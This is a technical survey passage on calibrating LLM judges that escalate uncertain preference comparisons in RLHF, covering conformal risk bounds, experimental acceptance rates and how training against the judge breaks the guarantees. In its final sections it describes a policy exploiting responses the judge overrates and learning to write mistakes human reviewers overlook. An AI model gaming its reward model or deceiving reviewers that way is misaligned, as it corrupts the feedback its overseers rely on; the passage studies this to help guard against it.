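If a judge accepts 20% of comparisons and meets a 5% limit on joint risk (the share of all comparisons that it both accepts and gets wrong), up to 0.05/0.20 = 25% of its accepted verdicts can be wrong. A developer who discards the escalated pairs trains the policy only on accepted verdicts, so they need a limit on selective risk, which is the error rate among those verdicts.

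Conformal risk control cannot directly guarantee a limit on selective risk, the error rate among accepted verdicts, because that rate can rise when the threshold becomes stricter. Suppose the 100 accepted pairs with the widest score gaps include 15 errors and the other 500 include 45. Accepting all 600 gives an error rate of 10%, but accepting only the top 100 gives 15%. Reward models may well behave like this, since the 2022 study of helpful and harmless assistants found that its models were less well calibrated at high scores. The last step of the proof then fails, because it requires that a stricter threshold never increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this monotonicity, their procedure's expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target.

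### A binomial bound, tested from strict to loose

One way to certify selective risk is to calculate how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were too high. Suppose a threshold accepts 500 calibration pairs. If its true error rate were exactly 10%, the number of errors would follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 50. The developer chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability of certifying a bad threshold, and certifies the threshold only if the probability of seeing as few errors as were observed, or fewer, is below δ under this distribution.

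With δ = 0.1, this allows at most 40 errors. A binomial variable with 500 trials and a 10% error rate is at most 40 with probability 0.0751 and at most 41 with probability 0.1001, which is just above δ.

If the developer tests hundreds of thresholds on the same calibration pairs, one might pass by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) account for this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of tests. They use binary search, which takes ten tests for 1,000 calibration pairs, so each test has a δ of 0.01. The number of errors allowed among 500 accepted pairs then falls from 40 to 34.

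*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tests the thresholds in a fixed order, so it does not have to divide δ among them. The procedure starts with a strict threshold, loosens it step by step, stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. It can choose a threshold whose true error rate is above α only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test. The probability of that is at most δ, however many thresholds come later. This bound holds even if selective risk is not monotone.

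Even with no errors, a threshold must accept at least 22 pairs to pass at α = δ = 0.1, because 0.9^21 is still above 0.1. The fixed sequence therefore has to start at a threshold that accepts at least that many. The sequence may also stop too soon. If the 100 most confident verdicts include 15 errors, the developer never reaches the looser thresholds, even if one of them would have passed.

*Learn then Test* generalizes this approach. For each threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the risk is too high and certifies the threshold if it can reject that hypothesis, with a correction for multiple tests. It works for any bounded loss, monotone or not. Jung and colleagues also use the binomial test for a chain of judges ordered from cheap to expensive. They calibrate each judge on the pairs that earlier judges declined, and divide δ by the number of judges.

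### An error budget

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, propose a less demanding rule. Let S be 1 if the judge accepts a calibration pair and 0 if it escalates, and let E be 1 if its verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. The developer chooses the loosest threshold for which

sum of S(E − α) over the calibration pairs ≤ −1.

With α = 0.1, the rule keeps a total that rises by 0.9 for each wrong accepted verdict and falls by 0.1 for each correct one. The total must end at −1 or lower, to leave enough room for the most that a single new pair could add. For 500 accepted pairs, the total is the number of errors minus 50, so the rule allows at most 49 errors.

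The developer's original threshold fails this test by one error. With 600 accepted pairs and 60 errors, the sum is 0, and the threshold would have passed with 59. The binomial test would allow only 50 errors in 600. The stricter threshold from the discussion of Chow's rule, which had 35 errors in 500, meets the budget and also passes the binomial test, which bounds its error rate at 8.7%. Fixed-order testing would also require every threshold stricter than this one to pass.

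The allowances of 49 and 40 differ because the two rules are meant to give different guarantees. The budget rule is meant to keep the error rate at or below 10% on average over possible calibration sets, so a set that gives a threshold with 8% error can offset one that gives 12%. The binomial test is meant to keep the error rate within that limit for at least 90% of individual calibration sets. It therefore leaves a margin for sampling error, which here has a standard deviation of about 6.7 errors. A threshold with a true error rate of 10% would have 49 or fewer errors, and so pass the budget rule, in 48% of calibration sets. A threshold with a true error rate of 12% would pass the budget rule about 7% of the time and the binomial test less than 1% of the time.

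More labels bring the two rules closer together. With 5,000 accepted calibration pairs, the budget rule allows 499 errors and the binomial test allows 472, or 9.4%. A guarantee that holds on average may be enough for a developer who draws a fresh calibration set every round, since lucky and unlucky draws will tend to cancel out. A developer who calibrates once and uses the threshold for a whole training run has more reason to use the stricter test.

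### The flaw in the budget rule's proof

The budget rule can let selective risk exceed α on average over calibration sets, although Badshah and colleagues state a theorem that it cannot. A short example shows why the theorem is false as stated.

Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of pairs and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. No threshold can bring its error rate down to 10%, so a valid rule should have it escalate everything. But if its ten most confident calibration verdicts all happen to be right, they add 10 × 0.1 = 1 to the budget, which is enough for the budget rule to accept a threshold. This happens with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%, and the judge may also pass at looser thresholds. Whenever it passes, its error rate on new pairs is 20%. When it fails, no verdicts are accepted, so the average error rate among accepted verdicts remains 20%.

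The proof wrongly treats the new pair as interchangeable with the calibration pairs after the threshold has been chosen. Badshah and colleagues equate the expected loss on the new pair with the average expected loss over all n + 1 pairs at the same threshold. But the rule picks that threshold because the calibration pairs have few errors there, without using the new pair. Conformal risk control avoids this problem by comparing its threshold with λ′, which depends on all the pairs equally, and then using monotonicity. The budget rule's loss is not monotone, because loosening the threshold can add either a correct verdict or an error.

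Two other papers from 2026 confirm that something more is needed. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) extend conformal risk control to non-monotone losses and find that choosing a threshold at least as strict as the ideal one is no longer enough. Their limit has an extra term, which depends on how smoothly the loss changes with the threshold and how far the threshold moves when one calibration pair is replaced. Their theorem does not cover the budget rule, because its loss jumps when a pair crosses the threshold.

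*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) analyzes almost the same rule, with 0 in place of −1. The size of the correction depends on how many calibration pairs the chosen threshold can move past when the developer removes one pair. If the judge's confidence ranks its verdicts well, the error rate crosses the target once and cleanly, and the threshold hardly moves. If the error rate stays close to the target over a wide range of thresholds, removing a single pair can move the threshold a long way.

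In Angelopoulos's test on 1,000 calibration images, the estimated correction was 0.006. Without it, accuracy among the accepted predictions was just below the 90% target. The correction applies to the budget loss, which averages over all cases, so its effect on selective risk is 0.006 divided by the acceptance rate. That is one percentage point at 60% acceptance and three points at 20%. The paper's corollary on selective accuracy leaves out this division, so its bound is too optimistic.

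An older remedy, suggested in *Conformal Risk Control*, makes the loss monotone by replacing each pair's loss at a given threshold with its worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one, but here it would make the judge escalate every pair. A correct verdict counts 0.1 in the judge's favor only while the judge accepts it, and counts zero once a stricter threshold escalates it. Its worst loss is therefore always zero, so the judge can never build up the required surplus.

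The budget rule may still work well in practice. In Badshah and colleagues' experiments, average error stayed just under the target. The rule is probably a good approximation when the judge's confidence is informative, but a developer should not describe its threshold as certified.

### Certifying a whole batch

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) presents SCoRE, a method with a valid proof. SCoRE uses e-values, a tool from hypothesis testing. For each new pair, it computes a non-negative number e from the calibration data and the judge's confidence. The pair's unknown loss, L, is between 0 and 1, and e is constructed so that L × e is at most 1 on average.

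Suppose the judge accepts a verdict only when e is at least 1/α. For every accepted verdict, α × e is then at least 1, so the loss L is at most α × L × e. Averaged over all pairs, the loss from accepted verdicts is at most α. This bounds the joint risk. When every verdict is either right or wrong, the method makes the same decisions as conformal risk control.

To limit the error rate among accepted verdicts, Bai and Jin consider a batch of new pairs together. For each threshold, the developer estimates the number of errors in the new batch by scaling up the number of calibration errors, with one added for safety. They divide this estimate by the number of new pairs the judge would accept, and use the loosest threshold at which the result is at most α. When verdicts are either right or wrong, a slightly modified version of this method is equivalent to an earlier one called conformal selection.

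Suppose a threshold accepts 10,000 of 20,000 new pairs, and the judge made 49 accepted errors in the calibration set. The estimated number of errors among the new accepted pairs is 20,000 × 50/1,001 ≈ 999, just under 10% of them. One more calibration error would raise the estimate to 1,019, which is above 10%. The rule therefore allows at most 49 calibration errors, the same as the budget rule.

This guarantee limits the average share of errors among the accepted verdicts in a batch, and it counts a batch with no accepted verdicts as having no errors. Counting empty batches this way matters when a judge's confidence is uninformative. If 20% of the judge's accepted verdicts are wrong whenever it accepts any, it can meet a 10% limit only by escalating the whole batch at least half the time. The guarantee would then hold, but a developer with one of the other batches would still face a 20% error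 rate among the accepted verdicts.

When a judge decides one pair at a time, the batch guarantee limits only the joint risk, which is the probability that a verdict is both accepted and wrong. Bai and Jin say that the error rate among accepted verdicts can be difficult to control with a finite sample and no assumptions about the model. The measure that their batch guarantee limits approaches that error rate as batches grow. RLHF suits the method in this respect because its comparisons already arrive in large rounds.

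The table compares the rules for a calibration set of 1,000 pairs of which the judge accepts 500, with α = 0.1.

| Rule | Accepted errors allowed | What the 10% limit applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 99 | Accepted errors as a share of all comparisons, on average over calibration sets |
| Budget rule | 49 | Error rate among accepted verdicts, on average over calibration sets, but only approximately |
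| Conformal selection, with half the new batch accepted | 49 | Average error share in a batch, counted as zero if the judge accepts nothing |
| Binomial test in a fixed order, δ = 0.1 | 40 | Error rate among accepted verdicts, for at least 90% of calibration sets |

Bai and Jin also work out which pairs a judge should accept first when some are more valuable to automate than others. With plenty of calibration data, the best order for limiting selective risk ranks pairs from lowest to highest by their expected loss minus α, divided by the value of accepting them. Suppose α is 10%. A tax comparison has a 12% chance of error and would cost $20 for an expert to label, while a limerick comparison has an 11% chance of error and would cost 50 cents to label. The judge should accept the tax verdict first, even though ranking by confidence alone would put it second, because it saves far more money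 for each point of excess risk.

### No promise about a particular pair or group

All these guarantees are marginal, meaning they average over the kinds of pairs the judge is given. Suppose 450 of the 500 accepted calibration pairs are short and include 15 errors, while the other 50 are long and include 20. The total is 35 errors, or 7%, which is within every limit in the table. But the error rate is 3% on short pairs and 40% on long ones, where the judge is little better than chance.

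The developer can certify long pairs separately if they define the group before looking at the errors, but this takes many more labels. At α = δ = 0.1, the binomial test allows only one error in 50 accepted pairs, or 2%, compared with 8% for 500 pairs. The developer must also divide δ among the groups if all the certificates are to hold at the same time. Separate tests for length, subject and language would soon exhaust a calibration set of 1,000 pairs, and they would not cover any group the developer had not defined.

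The guarantee applies to a single comparison only before anyone knows which pair will come up. Once the developer sees that one response is a long tax answer with an unfamiliar citation, the 10% limit no longer applies to the chance that this verdict is wrong. Prinster and colleagues consider such marginal guarantees natural for deciding whether to deploy a system, but less informative about individual decisions. They add that stronger guarantees need further assumptions or more conservative limits.

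In all these proofs, an error is a disagreement with the human label, so none of the limits covers mistakes that the judge and the annotators share.

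## How well do judges that escalate work in experiments?

When the calibration and test pairs come from the same dataset, judges with calibrated thresholds usually keep their error rates close to the target. The share of pairs they can decide at that error rate varies much more. With a 10% limit on errors among accepted verdicts, one small judge decided 2% of the pairs on a hard benchmark, while a larger judge decided 98% on an easy one. At those rates, people would have to label about 19,500 of 20,000 pairs in the first case and 340 in the second.

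### Measuring a judge's confidence

A language model prompted to compare two responses produces no score gap, so an escalation rule needs another measure of the model's confidence. The simplest is the probability the model assigns to its answer, "A" or "B". Another is a confidence figure the model writes when prompted for one. Jung and colleagues tested both on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat responses. GPT-4-turbo's choices matched people's on 72% of the pairs, and by either measure its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average, mostly because the confidence was too high.

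Calibrating a threshold corrects for uniform overconfidence, so how well confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones matters more. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for an uninformative score. For GPT-4-turbo, it was 64% with answer probabilities and 55% with stated confidence. For Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, it was 46% with answer probabilities, slightly worse than chance.

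Jung and colleagues' alternative, simulated annotators, shows the judge five comparisons with one annotator's choices, then asks it to judge the new pair. It repeats this for five annotators and averages the probabilities. The ranking score rose to 72% for GPT-4-turbo and 63% for Mistral-7B. Most of the benefit probably comes from averaging over several prompts rather than from imitating different people's tastes. In a control experiment where the examples carried random labels, GPT-4-turbo's score still rose to 70.5%, about four-fifths of the full improvement.

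Badshah and colleagues use only two queries, one for each order of the responses, because judges often favor a response for its position. If a judge gives response A 95% when A comes first and 45% when it comes second, the average is 70%, and the pair is much more likely to go to a person. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, averaging the two orders raised the ranking score of Qwen2.5-14B from 70% to 78%. The score of the larger Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 74.1% to 74.4%. Stated confidence was close to useless for every judge they tried on their three main benchmarks.

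### How many verdicts the judges keep

Jung and colleagues tested a chain of judges, or cascade, that passes each pair from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 until one is confident enough, and leaves the pair undecided if none is. They set the confidence thresholds with the binomial test on 500 labelled pairs and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data.

On Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes on which of two chatbots answered better, the target was 85% agreement with people. The cascade decided 63.2% of the pairs and met the target in 91.0% of splits, in line with the 90% that the test guarantees. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of these decisions. When GPT-4 decided every pair, it agreed with people about 78% of the time and never met the target.

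Simpler thresholds often missed the target. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence was at least 85% kept 95% of the pairs but met the target in only 0.1% of splits. Choosing the loosest threshold with under 15% error on the calibration set, with no margin for sampling error, met the target in 54% of splits.

The full cascade, with five simulated annotators, cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one simulated annotator, it cost 0.66 times as much as the GPT-4 baseline and still decided 60.9% of the pairs. A developer on a budget would lose little by using the cheaper version.

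Badshah and colleagues tested the budget rule on single judges, using 2,000 pairs per benchmark, half of them for calibration. With a 10% error target, the average error among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9% across four judges and three main benchmarks. The share of verdicts accepted ranged from 24.6% to 98.3%. The table gives results for two of the judges, including results on two additional, harder benchmarks, PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) and JudgeBench (knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code).

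| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B: error if it decides everything | Qwen2.5-7B: accepted at 10% target | Qwen2.5-14B: error if it decides everything | Qwen2.5-14B: accepted at 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 19% | 59% | 13% | 89% |
| Chatbot Arena | 23% | 43% | 21% | 47% |
| MT-Bench | 26% | 25% | 23% | 50% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 29% | 14% | 32% | 20% |
| JudgeBench | 42% | 2% | 40% | 11% |

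The 98.3% figure comes from Qwen2.5-32B on RewardBench, where the judge was wrong on only 10.6% of pairs before any escalation, so it needed to escalate very few. High acceptance can therefore reflect an easy benchmark as much as a good escalation rule. All these judges are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which would probably escalate fewer pairs at the same target.

Error rates varied considerably between splits. On MT-Bench, Skywork-Critic, a model built specifically for judging, had an average error of 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, so its error rate was probably above 10% in nearly half the splits. Splits in which a judge accepts nothing also appear to count as having no errors, which would help explain why Qwen2.5-7B averaged only 5.2% error on JudgeBench.

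Badshah and colleagues report that their method accepted 25% to 54% of MT-Bench pairs, depending on the judge, while the method of Jung and colleagues accepted 17% to 23%. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the two calibration rules because Badshah and colleagues changed how Jung's simulated annotators measure confidence. Their version counts votes among five runs, so confidence can take only three values, whereas the original averages probabilities. Jung's binomial test also allows fewer errors than Badshah's budget rule, but only nine fewer among 500 accepted calibration pairs.

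### Noisy labels in the calibration set

The quality of the calibration labels mattered more than their number. Llama-3.1-70B accepted 50% of MT-Bench pairs with 200 calibration labels and 55% with 1,000. When Badshah and colleagues randomly flipped 5% of the 1,000 labels, acceptance fell to 15%, and when they flipped 10%, it fell to 2%.

A short calculation explains the collapse. If the judge's true error rate is r and a share e of the labels is wrong at random, the error rate that the developer measures is

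r + e − 2re.

With 5% of labels flipped, a measured error rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate of 5.6%, close to what Badshah and colleagues observed on the clean test labels. With 10% flipped, the judge would have to make no errors to reach the same measured rate. The rule stays safe under this kind of noise, but it sends almost everything to people.

Preference labels are often much noisier than that, because two annotators typically agree on only about 70% of pairs. A developer who collects one label per calibration pair may find that few verdicts can meet a target of 10% disagreement, however good the judge is. They could accept a looser target, or pay for several labels per pair and calibrate on the majority. Jung and colleagues used majority labels on a dataset of summaries, where their cascade decided 55.7% of pairs at a target of 90% agreement.

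### Which pairs the judges escalate

Jung and colleagues collected three to five new labels on each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs to see which pairs their cascade escalated. An average of 90.2% of annotators chose the majority's response on accepted pairs, compared with 81.5% on escalated pairs. Accepted and escalated pairs did not differ significantly in the relative length of the two responses or in how many words the responses shared.

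The difference in agreement is larger than it looks, because the majority share is high even when people choose at random. It would average 75% with three people and 69% with four or five. The results imply that two randomly chosen annotators would agree on roughly two-thirds of the escalated pairs and a little over 80% of the accepted ones.

A single human label would probably add little on the escalated pairs. GPT-4 with five simulated annotators agreed with Arena users on 78.5% of all pairs. At the 85% target, the cascade accepted 63.2% of pairs and agreed with users on 85.8% of those. If GPT-4 alone would have matched the cascade on the accepted pairs, it must have agreed with users on about 66% of the rest, roughly as often as one person agrees with another. This estimate is imprecise because the agreement study used a 90% target and different annotators. Still, a developer who escalates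 such pairs will probably need several labels for each.

### Choosing among more than two responses

Training algorithms often sample several responses to each prompt, and a judge could pick the best one instead of comparing them in pairs. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that a judge's confidence becomes a poor guide to its accuracy as the number of candidates grows. They compared 20 confidence thresholds two at a time and counted how often the stricter one gave lower agreement with people. This should never happen if confidence ranks verdicts well, and should happen about half the time if confidence is uninformative. For Qwen2.5-72B choosing among summaries, it happened in 14% of comparisons with 5 candidates, 24% with 10 and 34% with 20. For the smaller Llama-3-8B on Chatbot Arena, the figure reached 46% with 20 candidates.

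Li and colleagues attribute this to the judge dividing its probability among more responses, several of which may be nearly as good as the best. Their remedy has two stages. Conformal prediction first finds a shortlist that contains the human's choice with a set probability, such as 90%. The judge then accepts its choice from the shortlist only if that choice leads the runner-up by a calibrated margin. Within each stage, stricter thresholds lowered agreement in at most 8% of comparisons.

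With 10 candidates and a target of 81% agreement, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 64% of cases on the summaries and met the target in 96% of splits. A one-stage version that used the same type of confidence score accepted 50% of cases and met the target in 73% of splits.

The one-stage success rates are surprisingly low. The fixed-order binomial test should choose a bad threshold in at most 10% of calibration sets, even when confidence is a poor guide to which judgments are wrong. Sampling error in the test data explains part of the shortfall. With the data split equally between calibration and testing, a correctly chosen threshold would appear to miss its target in about 18% of splits, but some one-stage versions missed it about half the time.

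Better abstention also cannot explain all of the two-stage method's advantage. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 64% of cases and was right on 88% of those, or 56% of all cases. When it chose directly among all ten candidates, it was right on only 52%. Shortlisting must therefore have improved some of the choices. The finding that confidence is worse at separating right choices from wrong ones when there are more candidates is better supported than the size of the two-stage gain. The guarantee for the whole procedure also needs the extra assumption that the shortlist is less likely to have missed the human's choice when the judge is more confident.

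### Panels of judges

Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, tested whether several judges could decide more pairs than a single judge could. They collected human labels on 1,800 pairs of dialogue responses, with three annotators discussing any pair they disagreed on. They then used conformal risk control to limit the joint risk to 10%.

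Three runs of the same model with different prompts, combined by majority vote, decided more pairs than a single run. The share decided rose from 82% to 97% on emotional-support dialogues, from 35% to 50% on social chat and from 46% to 57% on dialogues from English exams. Three different models sharing one threshold did worse than the three runs of one model. Their probabilities have different ranges, so a threshold that suits one model may be so high for another that the second model almost always abstains.

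Giving each model its own calibrated threshold and then taking a vote raised acceptance, but joint risk rose to between 11.8% and 15.4%, above the 10% limit, because calibrating each judge separately does not calibrate their vote. Cheng and colleagues instead keep the ratios between the separate thresholds and calibrate a single multiplier for the whole panel. This kept joint risk within the limit and accepted more pairs than the other valid ways of combining different models. On social chat, however, it accepted 46% of pairs, slightly fewer than one model run three times. Their proof treats the ratios as fixed, although they are estimated from the same calibration pairs as the multiplier. Estimating the ratios on separate pairs would fix the proof.

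Joint risk can make a judge look more reliable than it is, as in the social-chat results. The three runs of one model had a joint risk of 9.7% and accepted 49.5% of pairs, so about 20% of the accepted verdicts were wrong. If the vote had decided every pair, it would have been wrong on 27% of them. Leaving half the pairs undecided therefore cut the error rate by only about a quarter.

### Routing uncertain pairs while a policy trains

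Of these experiments, Xu and colleagues' comes closest to the developer's problem, because they used an escalating reward model to train a policy. They built the pairwise reward model on Llama-3.1-8B and trained it on about 6,800 human comparisons. It sends uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

Their uncertainty score measures how far a pair lies from the training data. The reward model turns each pair into a vector of features, φ, and computes

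u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ).

Here λ is a scaling constant, and the matrix Σ makes φᵀΣφ small in directions where training pairs were plentiful. An unusual pair therefore gets a high u even if the predicted score gap is wide.

Such a score requires a prediction that the data can determine. Comparisons determine only the difference between two responses' rewards, so Xu and colleagues compute the score for pairs. Their training algorithm also uses only these differences. It credits each response with the amount by which its reward r_i exceeds the average reward of the other K − 1 responses to the prompt, which equals the average of the pairwise differences r_i − r_j.

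The first test of the router used RM-Bench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model judges responses by their content rather than their style. The table compares the router with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1.

| Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
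| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Uncertainty helps to find the pairs on which the stronger model is most useful. Routing 44.1% of pairs gave 69% of the improvement available from routing them all. But the reward model still made many mistakes on the pairs it kept. It got about 23% of them wrong if DeepSeek-R1 was as accurate on the routed pairs as on the whole benchmark, and somewhat fewer if the routed pairs were also harder for DeepSeek-R1.

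The gains in training were small. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 19,500 prompts, with four responses to each. The resulting policy's win rate against an older GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark was 28.1% with no routing, 29.8% with the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs routed, and 28.5% with a similar number routed at random. The confidence intervals extend about two points either way. In another run, routing 6.4% of pairs at random lowered the win rate to 26.5%, even though DeepSeek-R1 is the better judge, so differences of this size may well be noise. Results on two other benchmarks were similarly close. Language models also graded all three benchmarks, so the experiment does not show whether people would prefer the resulting policy.

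The same uncertainty threshold can escalate very different shares of pairs on different data. A threshold of 1.30 escalated 44.1% of RM-Bench pairs but 9.0% of the pairs during training. A developer who used the benchmark to estimate the number of human labels for training would have planned for almost five times as many as needed.

Xu and colleagues leave routing to human annotators for future work. The other four studies sent escalated pairs to a stronger model or left them undecided, so none of the five measured how much human labels on those pairs would improve a policy.

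### Moving a threshold to new responses

Jung and colleagues tested their cascade on responses from models absent from the calibration set. They randomly split the Chatbot Arena data into two halves with no models in common, then calibrated on one half and tested on the other. At the 85% target, the share of judgments accepted fell from 63.2% to 55.4%, but the cascade still met the target in 91.0% of splits.

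This result is reassuring for a developer who wants to evaluate a new chatbot with an old threshold. It is weak evidence about training, because the split was random and neither half was consistently harder over 1,000 repetitions. The experiment also included no model trained to win the judges' approval.

When Badshah and colleagues moved thresholds between whole benchmarks, error rates sometimes exceeded the target. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 59% of RewardBench pairs with 9.8% error. With the same threshold on Chatbot Arena, it accepted 63% with 14.9% error. Qwen2.5-32B accepted 98% of pairs on both, but its error rate rose from 9.8% to 20.3%. Thresholds moved from either of the harder main benchmarks to RewardBench were too strict, giving error rates between 3.5% and 6.7% and more escalation than necessary. When thresholds moved between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which are similarly difficult,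 error rates stayed between 7.9% and 12.2%.

When Badshah and colleagues applied the RewardBench thresholds to the harder pairs in Chatbot Arena, the judges' error rate rose by half or more, while the share of judgments accepted hardly changed. A developer who tracked only the number of escalations would have missed the increase in errors.

None of these five studies tests a threshold under training. To do so, a developer would calibrate the threshold on responses from π_0, train the policy on the judge's verdicts, and then collect human labels on pairs from the trained policy that the judge accepts. Only Xu and colleagues train a policy, and theirs is the only study that does not calibrate its thresholds on human labels.

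## Why does training against the judge break the guarantee, and how badly?

The conformal guarantees depend on a new pair being equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of the calibration pairs. Training against the judge breaks this condition because each update favors responses that the judge scores highly, including those it overrates. Confident errors can therefore become much more common than in the calibration set.

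### Selecting for high scores selects for errors

Suppose the judge's score for a response is the response's true quality plus an independent error. Both are normally distributed with a mean of zero, and the standard deviation is 1 for quality and 0.5 for the error. On responses from π_0, the judge is right on average. If we sample 16 of these responses for each prompt and keep the one with the highest score, that score averages 1.97, while the response's true quality averages 1.58. Selection has improved the responses, but the judge now overrates them by 0.39 on average.

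Reinforcement learning does something similar over many small updates. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Flip Side of RLHF* that, under certain conditions, an update that raises the policy's reward also raises the reward model's training loss on the policy's responses. One condition is that optimizing the policy exposes the reward model's errors. This assumes most of what one would want to prove, so the result describes the mechanism more than it shows how often it occurs.

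Protein engineers have the same problem. They train a model to predict a protein's fitness, design proteins that the model rates highly, and then want to know whether to trust its predictions for those designs. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) named this feedback covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. Exchangeability fails because the new inputs come from a different distribution and because that distribution depends on the data already collected. In RLHF, the policy depends on the labels that trained the judge. It can also depend on the calibration set, because the threshold set on it determines which of the judge's verdicts enter the policy update.

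### Responses, people and the judge can all change

Training always changes which responses occur. If nothing else changes, this is covariate shift, and a person shown a given pair is as likely to prefer A as before. Fannjiang and colleagues make the equivalent assumption for proteins, where it is safe because a given sequence has a fixed fitness. For preferences, the assumption is about the annotators, and it would fail if the developer hired different people, rewrote the guidelines, or kept the same people long enough for them to start checking citations. If checking citations led annotators to reverse their choice on 3% of all pairs, and the judge had been deciding those pairs correctly, joint risk would rise by three percentage points even if the policy stayed the same.

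A policy that learns to write mistakes people overlook does not violate the assumption, because hurried reviewers would have accepted the same false citation if π_0 had written it before training. The guarantee concerns agreement with human labels, so this kind of deception makes the labels less valuable but does not make the mathematics wrong.

Retraining the judge is a separate problem, because each threshold is calibrated for a particular judge. If retraining doubles every score gap, a threshold of 1.4 will accept pairs whose gap used to be 0.7. The developer can fix this by scoring the old calibration pairs with the new judge and choosing a new threshold, provided the new judge was not trained on those pairs. But the calibration responses will still come from π_0.

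Retraining on new preference data helps the judge itself. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that the gap between the learned reward and a simulated true reward narrowed with each round of retraining, although the two still diverged when the policy moved far from its starting point. More labels on π_0's responses may not help as much. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that a reward model too simple to represent human preferences exactly converges, even with unlimited data, to the best fit for π_0's responses, which is generally not the best fit for π_t's.

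The bounds below assume that only the responses change.

### What a limit on the density ratio guarantees

Under covariate shift, the developer can calculate how much more probable each pair has become. For responses y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x, Ackermann and colleagues give the density ratio as

w = [π_t(y₁|x) · π_t(y₂|x)] / [π_0(y₁|x) · π_0(y₂|x)].

The probability of the prompt and the probability of the human's choice cancel out of the ratio because neither has changed. If training makes one response 20 times as probable and the other 3 times as probable, the pair becomes 60 times as probable. The ratio is finite for a language model that gives every response some probability, though it can be very large. Developers can use these ratios to reweight the calibration data, and the ratios also limit how much damage a shift can do.

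Let ℓ be the probability that the judge accepts a given pair and a person disagrees with its verdict. The joint risk on π_0 is the average of ℓ over pairs from π_0. The joint risk on π_t is the average of w × ℓ over the same pairs. If w is never more than M,

joint risk on π_t ≤ M × joint risk on π_0.

The developer in the running example has a joint risk of 6%, so if no pair becomes more than twice as probable, the risk stays at or below 12%. The inequality holds at every threshold, so it still holds under the feedback that Fannjiang and colleagues describe, as long as M limits the ratio whatever the calibration data turn out to be. If M limits the ratio for a single response and both responses come from π_t, the limit for the pair is M².

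M is known for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from π_0 and returns the one with the highest score. A response can be returned only if it is among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n times its probability under π_0, so M = n.

Call a response confidently misjudged if the judge would accept a verdict in its favor against an ordinary response that people prefer. Suppose this is true of 0.5% of π_0's responses, or one in 200. The selected response can be one of them only if at least one of the n draws is, which has probability

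1 − 0.995ⁿ.

If 0.5% of responses are misjudged, the chance that at least one of n draws is misjudged is 7.7% for n = 16 and 27% for n = 64. These are upper limits on how often the selected response is misjudged, reached when every misjudged response outscores every other response. If the misjudged responses have the same distribution of scores as the rest, selection leaves their share at 0.5%. In an intermediate case, they are scattered at random through the top-scoring tenth of responses and make up 5% of it. Their share after selection is then 4.1% at n = 16 and 5.0% at n = 64, and drawing more samples hardly raises it further.

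These figures apply when the developer compares a selected response with an ordinary one from π_0. If both responses come from best-of-n sampling, then in the worst case exactly one is misjudged in 14% of pairs at n = 16 and 40% at n = 64, up from 1% before selection.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyzes a version of best-of-N sampling that favors high-scoring samples without always choosing the top one. When the reward model is wrong, a moderate preference for high scores gives the best theoretical trade-off for a given number of samples.

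### What the KL divergence guarantees

Reinforcement learning sets no such limit on the density ratio. Developers usually track the KL divergence, which gives a weaker guarantee because it only averages the log ratio. Even when the KL divergence is small, the policy can make a few responses vastly more probable while leaving the probabilities of most others almost unchanged.

To derive the guarantee, sort all labelled pairs into two bins, one for accepted errors and one for everything else. Merging outcomes into bins can never increase the KL divergence, a fact known as the data-processing inequality. If joint risk is p on π_0 and q on π_t, and the divergence between the two distributions of pairs is D, then

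q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ D.

*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) uses the same step to prove that its conformal sets stay valid under a limited shift. For p = 0.5%, the largest q that satisfies the inequality is 18% at 0.5 nats and 51% at 2 nats. At 0.5 nats, the policy reaches this worst case when it multiplies the probability of every misjudged pair by about 37 and that of every other pair by about 0.82.

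Training logs normally record the divergence per response. Two responses drawn independently from π_t have twice that divergence as a pair, so 0.5 nats per response means 1 nat for the pair, and 0.5% can become 30%. At 2 nats per response, or 4 for the pair, 0.5% can become 84%.

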